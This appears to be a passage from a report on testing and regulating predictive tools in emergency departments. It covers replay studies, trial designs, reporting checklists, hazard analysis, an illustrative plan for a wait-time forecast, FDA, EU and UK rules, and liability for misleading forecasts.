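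Before a live trial, researchers sometimes estimate a model's benefit by replaying the records of past visits. *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* (Van der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a model that predicts hospital admission at St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands. The researchers trained the model on visits up to May 2022, then replayed about 47,300 later ones. For the first three hours of each visit, the model estimated the chance of admission every ten minutes from the latest data. Once the estimate passed 50%, the researchers counted the patient as a predicted admission, even if the estimate later fell.

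For patients the model correctly predicted would be admitted, its predicted probability of admission passed 50% after a median of 20 minutes. Clinicians ordered admission for admitted patients after a median of 131 minutes. The researchers describe the 111-minute difference as a potential saving for each correctly predicted patient. By comparison, stays in Rochester were 12 minutes shorter when staff could see a live admission forecast.

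The estimate of 111 minutes depends on several assumptions:

- **Staff could order admission as soon as the model passed 50%.** In practice a doctor may still need to examine the patient, wait for a scan or decide which ward is suitable. The model's strongest inputs were orders for blood tests, so it was partly picking up what clinicians already suspected.
- **An earlier order would get the patient a bed earlier.** If the wards are full, the patient spends the 111 minutes boarding instead.
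- **Wrong predictions would cost little.** The saving counts only correct predictions, but after 20 minutes nobody knows which ones are correct. In the replay, 32% of the predicted admissions went home. The hospital's bed coordinators thought needless bed requests would have little impact, but in a fuller hospital they could keep another patient waiting.

Van der Haas and colleagues acknowledge that the real saving may be smaller than 111 minutes, and they plan a live study. Their figure is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of what the hospital would gain.

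*AI as an intervention* recommends a more careful use of old records called off-policy evaluation. Researchers find past cases in which staff did what the model would have advised, and weight them so that together they resemble all patients. This works only if the records include every important reason for the staff's decisions and there are enough matching cases. At St. Antonius, three-quarters of admission orders came more than 75 minutes after arrival, so the records contain little evidence of what happens when a doctor orders admission after 20 minutes.

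### Live trials, small and large

In a small supervised trial, a few staff use the forecast while researchers watch and can stop it. This exposes errors in how staff use the forecast, such as a nurse reading a 30% risk as low when the hospital meant it as a warning. It can also show that a forecast comes at the wrong moment. Engstrom and colleagues could show their falls alert only at discharge, later than they wanted, because some of the necessary information wasn't in the computer before then. They also had to set the alert's threshold according to how many patients the falls clinic could see each week.

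A small trial usually has too few patients to show an effect on deaths or long stays. Staff may also be more careful while researchers are watching, so a tool can look easier to use in the trial than it will be in routine use.

A randomised trial can detect the most important failure, which is an accurate forecast that staff use but that doesn't help patients. One type is a stepped rollout, in which departments start using the tool one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. Each month, researchers can compare departments that have the tool with those that don't yet. This design suits hospitals that want every department to get the tool eventually. But because more departments have it in the later months, the analysis must separate its effect from other changes over time, which is difficult with only three or four departments.

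Hospitals can also build randomisation into the software. Corbin and colleagues' system can show or withhold a prediction at random, so a hospital could move from a silent trial to a randomised one without rebuilding anything.

### What the checklists ask for

Researchers have written checklists for different stages of testing.

| Checklist | What it is for | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reports on building or testing a prediction model | Who the patients were, how and when staff recorded the inputs and outcome, how the researchers handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including in different groups |
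| PROBAST+AI | Judging whether such a study is biased and applies to the reader's patients | Whether there are problems with the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome or the analysis |
| DECIDE-AI | Reports on small live trials | How staff used the tool, when they overrode it, and what errors and safety problems occurred |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports on randomised trials | Which version the trial tested, what inputs it needed, how it fitted into the work of staff, and how the researchers handled errors |

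A related checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan for a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out similar stages of testing for models that help choose heart medicines. It adds that trial plans and reports should explain how developers will update the model. If developers change the model during the trial, readers need to know which version produced the result.

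Both recent studies of Epic's second version followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. This makes them easier to check, but a study can report every item and still describe a useless model. Readers can also use PROBAST+AI to judge the methods. A reader who checked whether every input was available at the time of the prediction would have questioned the diagnosis codes in the falls model, and one who checked how the researchers defined the outcome would have noticed that Epic dated sepsis from the doctor's own response.

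### Listing what could go wrong

Accuracy tests show how often a forecast is wrong. In a hazard analysis, the hospital lists, for each way the forecast can be wrong, who would act on it, what harm could follow and what would prevent that harm. The table gives examples.

| What goes wrong | Who acts on it | Possible harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted wait is too short | A nurse who plans no recheck | A patient deteriorates unnoticed | Set recheck times by triage level, never by the forecast |
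| The predicted wait is too long | A patient with chest pain who goes home | Late treatment | Ask patients to speak to a nurse before they leave |
| The display freezes | Patients and ambulance crews choosing a hospital | A longer journey to a crowded department | Show the time of the last update, and blank the display when it is too old |
| A risk score is missing because there is no blood result yet | A doctor who takes a blank for a low risk | Late treatment | Show "not enough data" instead of a blank or a zero |
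| The model underestimates risk in patients who need an interpreter | A triage nurse | These patients wait too long | Test this group separately, and hide the score if it fails |

The hospital then rates each hazard's likelihood and severity to rank the hazards. Multiplying the two ratings can hide a hazard that needs attention, because a missed haemorrhage may be rare but fatal, while a frozen display may happen every month and mostly annoy people. A display that blanks itself when it stops updating is safer than a notice telling staff to check the time of the last update, because staff will forget to check on a busy night.

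A silent trial, in which software runs without doctors seeing its output, shows which errors really occur. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British team that tested its software this way and used the findings to prepare the hospital's formal safety case.

### An illustrative test plan for a wait forecast

The following plan is an illustration. Its limits are invented, and a real hospital would set its own with its doctors, nurses and patients.

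An emergency department with 40,000 visits a year wants to display a range of waits for each triage level, in the waiting room and online. Each range should cover 80% of patients, with 10% waiting less and 10% waiting longer. The hospital fits a model to two years of records and tests it on the third year.

The hospital tests the forecast separately at each triage level except level 1, where patients need immediate treatment and get no forecast. At every other level, the middle of the forecast range must have a lower median error than the four-hour rolling average. The model also fails if more than 5% of patients at any of these levels wait over 30 minutes longer than the top of their range.

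Between 75% and 85% of waits must fall inside the forecast's predicted range at each triage level and in each part of the day. In a group of 400 patients, chance alone can move this percentage by four points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger than that because patients on the same day share a queue, so the hospital calculates it by resampling whole days instead of individual patients.

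The hospital tests the forecast separately on the busiest tenth of days, about 36 in all, because overall coverage can look adequate even when coverage on those days is poor. Suppose those days account for 12% of patients. If the predicted range covers 55% of waits on those days and 83% on the others, overall coverage is still about 80%. The forecast passes only if no more than 15% of patients on the busiest days wait longer than the top of the range. The hospital picks the days by how full the department was when the model made its forecasts. If it picked the days with the longest waits, it would select those on which something unexpected went wrong, and even the best possible forecast would seem to underestimate waits.

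The hospital simulates how patients might respond to an online display of predicted waits, using real arrivals and travel times for its own department and its neighbours. It varies the share of walk-in patients who follow the display from 0 to 50%, and the age of the displayed figure from 5 to 30 minutes. The display can go ahead only if it doesn't lengthen average waits when up to 30% of patients follow it, which is about ten times the response in Hong Kong. The hospital also simulates some urgent patients staying at home when the displayed wait is very long. The simulation can't predict how many will do this, but it can estimate how many would miss treatment if a given share did.

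In live testing, the model first runs for eight weeks, including part of the winter, without displaying its forecasts. The display then appears only in the waiting room for two weeks, while a member of staff asks patients what they think the range means. If they understand it, the hospital shows the display on randomly chosen days and compares the share of patients who leave without being seen on days with and without it. The hospital needs about 14,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%. That would take at least eight months, and probably longer because patients share a queue.

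**Limits for switching off.** The hospital sets these before the display goes live, so nobody has to argue about them during a bad evening.

| Warning sign | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | No new forecast for 15 minutes | The display blanks itself |
| Waits beyond the range | 20 of the last 100 patients, when 10 would be expected | The display blanks itself until staff find the cause |
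| Poor coverage at one triage level | Below 70% over a month | Staff remove that level from the display |
| Urgent patients leaving | At levels 2 and 3, one percentage point more on days with the display | Staff stop the trial and review the cases |
| Serious harm | One case in which somebody relied on the display | Staff switch it off and investigate |

If patients' waits were independent, 20 or more in 100 would exceed the range by chance in only about one in 500 checks. Patients share a queue, so false alarms will be more common than that, but blanking the display for an hour does little harm. The computer counts a patient as soon as their wait passes the top of the range, because completed waits are slow to reflect a growing queue.

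The San Diego team also set limits in advance. It checked COMPOSER's accuracy every two weeks and planned to retrain the model if its performance fell too low (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*). Under the plan described here, the hospital first switches the display off and retrains the model only once it knows the cause, because retraining on waits that the display has already changed could make the next version worse.

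## What regulators and hospitals require

The law does not always require a hospital to test a forecast thoroughly before using it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the legal duties depend mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. A sepsis alert generally counts as a medical device, and a triage score probably does too. A public display of waits usually doesn't, although it can influence where sick people go.

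### When the FDA treats software as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
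- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 without changing the criteria, but it now applies them more leniently. Software that gives a single risk score still fails the third criterion. But if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could decide to enforce the rules without a new law.

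The fourth criterion matters most in an emergency department. A doctor choosing a long-term treatment has time to check how the software arrived at its suggestions, but a nurse responding to an alarm may not. The FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when people are in a hurry. Staff may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared.

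The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing, gives examples of when the agency would regulate such software. The agency would not enforce the rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it, because the doctor would have too little time to consider the basis for the prediction. But 24 hours is not a fixed cut-off, and use in acute care does not by itself make software a medical device.

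Automation bias is a good reason for caution, but staff can also rely on a tool too little. Doctors in the MARS-ED trial almost never changed a plan because of a risk score, and dispatchers in Copenhagen often did not act on alerts. A review before sale can check a tool's accuracy and instructions, but it can't ensure that staff use the tool well.

### Sepsis alerts and triage scores in the United States

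The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alerts a health professional. COMPOSER, TREWS and Epic's sepsis models fit that description. The Taiwanese heart-tracing alert would also fail the first criterion, because it analyses an electrical signal.

A triage score is probably a device under the FDA's reasoning, though the case is less clear-cut. TriageGO uses vital signs taken at one point in the visit, which the FDA generally does not count as a pattern, and this weighs against treating it as a device. But it recommends a specific triage level to a nurse who has to decide quickly. The FDA treats software as a device when it indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre, because that decision is urgent.

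Regulation can depend as much on a tool's intended use as on its model. The FDA might not enforce its requirements for a score like RISKINDEX, which predicts death within 31 days, if doctors used it only to plan later care. If the maker sold the same score as a way to decide who needs intensive care immediately, it would probably need FDA review.

The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool for emergency departments, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. It sorts patients into four risk groups and is authorised only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. This is a narrower use than COMPOSER's, which screens patients before anyone suspects sepsis. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, so readers cannot reliably tell from the guidance which tools the agency has reviewed.

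### The end of the federal transparency rules

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes" include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

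A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that federal certification will also stop checking how developers monitor drift.

ONC first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end removed 14, but it went ahead with dropping the transparency requirements for predictive tools. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. The government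 expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that total covers many unrelated changes and doesn't isolate the cost of the transparency requirements.

Most commenters opposed this change. Some argued that the information was mainly for the teams that buy software and oversee its safety, rather than for clinicians on shift. This objection is strong because a buyer who knew how Epic had defined sepsis, for example, would have had reason to doubt the accuracy it reported. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

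The antidiscrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital could meet these requirements and still use a model that is badly calibrated for all patients.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use. The same entry covers software that sets priorities for sending ambulances, so it would apply to a model like the one in the Swedish dispatch trial. A sepsis alert is high-risk for a different reason. EU device law requires an independent assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the Act automatically treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

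The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using a listed system, public hospitals must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

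The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare, but sets no minimum and does not say which measure to use. Unless technical standards are stricter, a maker could presumably declare a high AUROC and not report calibration.

These AI Act duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in medical devices. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they would start by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Medical device law still applies to sepsis alerts in the meantime.

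### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally treats software as a medical device if it applies an algorithm to a patient's data to guide diagnosis or treatment. That would include a sepsis alert and probably a triage score. In Great Britain, older rules inherited from the EU still put much of this software in the lowest-risk class, in which makers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

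The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further legally binding standards. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

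DCB0160 is especially relevant to forecasts because many of their hazards depend on the hospital where they are used. The maker of a triage score can test whether it ranks patients correctly, but only the hospital can find out whether its nurses read a blank score as low risk. The standards don't require a trial or a minimum accuracy, so their value depends on how honestly the hospital looks for hazards.

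### Why a display of waits can escape review

The table summarises how the three tools are likely to fare.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device and high-risk AI | Device, with NHS standards in England |
| Triage score | Probably a device | High-risk AI and probably a device | Probably a device, with NHS standards in England |
| Public display of waits | Not a device | Usually neither | Usually not a device, but NHS standards may apply in England |

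The FDA's examples of software that is not a medical device include software that provides emergency department wait times and software that manages bed spaces, because these products help run a facility and do not diagnose or treat anyone. Most forecasts for bed planners would therefore not count as medical devices either.

That reasoning suits a bed forecast better than a public display. In Ontario, sicker patients stayed away when predicted waits were very high, and in the Hong Kong simulation, a poor display nearly doubled the average wait when everyone followed it. Despite these possible effects on patients, the FDA does not review the display for safety, because it classifies software by its purpose.

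However, the FDA's guidance classifies software as a device if it gives medical recommendations to patients rather than professionals. A web page that shows a 45-minute wait is exempt, but an app that asks about chest pain and advises the user to drive to a quieter hospital probably isn't. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that the FDA can also claim authority over a product based on how its maker advertises it.

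In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 could cover a display of waits because it defines health software broadly. A hospital might argue, however, that the display is administrative and plays no part in direct care. Requiring a hazard log would be more proportionate than requiring full device approval, since the main dangers, such as outdated data and urgent patients staying at home, are easy to list and partly preventable.

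### Lighter rules or accuracy standards

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation keeps useful tools from patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the agency revised its guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes this large. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version said it imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the law.

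The evidence on forecasts partly supports this view. Models need local recalibration, and a hospital that had to seek approval for every adjustment might keep using an outdated version. The FDA reduces this problem by letting makers get planned changes approved in advance. An expensive review could also discourage hospitals from trying something like the simple three-item rule in the Saudi ward trial, which found fewer deaths with the rule.

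The history of Epic's first model is the best argument for stricter standards. The model was already in wide use when outside researchers found that it was much worse at ranking patients than the company had reported. Few hospitals have the staff to run such a test, and it is wasteful for each of them to discover the same fault separately.

A single minimum AUROC would still be a poor standard. Epic's second model did much better across all visits than among patients admitted from the emergency department, so a maker could meet the minimum by testing its model on patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. It would be more useful to require makers to publish how they defined the outcome, how many alerts were false and how well the predicted risks were calibrated, and to require hospitals to check those results locally. ONC is about to stop requiring much of that disclosure from makers.

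### What professional bodies ask for

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, check tools for bias, monitor them after launch, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals decide how accurate a tool must be. It could become more influential as federal transparency rules end, because it gives hospitals a reason to ask toolmakers for evidence.

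The most specific professional advice on displaying waits is still the American College of Emergency Physicians' recommendation to post the longest current wait and update it at least hourly. Staff can verify that number, unlike a forecast. But hourly updates may be too slow in a busy area where many people follow the display.

### Who answers for a wrong forecast

An English case shows that a hospital can be liable for giving a patient a misleading waiting time even when no software is involved. In 2010 Michael Darnley went to an emergency department in Croydon with a head injury. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the hospital trust had breached its duty to take reasonable care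 not to give misleading information about waits.

The ruling does not require exact forecasts, but a display could mislead people in the same way. The waits posted in Hong Kong, for example, are far longer than urgent patients usually wait. If an English hospital posted such a figure without explaining that urgent patients are seen sooner, and someone with a head injury went home because of it, the hospital would probably have a weak defence if it argued that the display was administrative.

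Responsibility for a risk score is harder to assign. The FDA's criteria assume that a clinician makes the final decision, so an injured patient in the United States would usually sue the clinician or the hospital for negligence. A doctor could face a claim for following a wrong score or for ignoring a correct one. American courts have not settled whether patients can sue the software's maker under the stricter rules for defective products. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive will let patients sue the maker without proving that it was careless, if the software was placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

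The outcome of a lawsuit may depend on records of what the software displayed and what staff did next, whoever is sued. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to log every alert that staff override. A hospital that keeps only the final triage level may be unable to show whether the mistake came from the nurse or the model.
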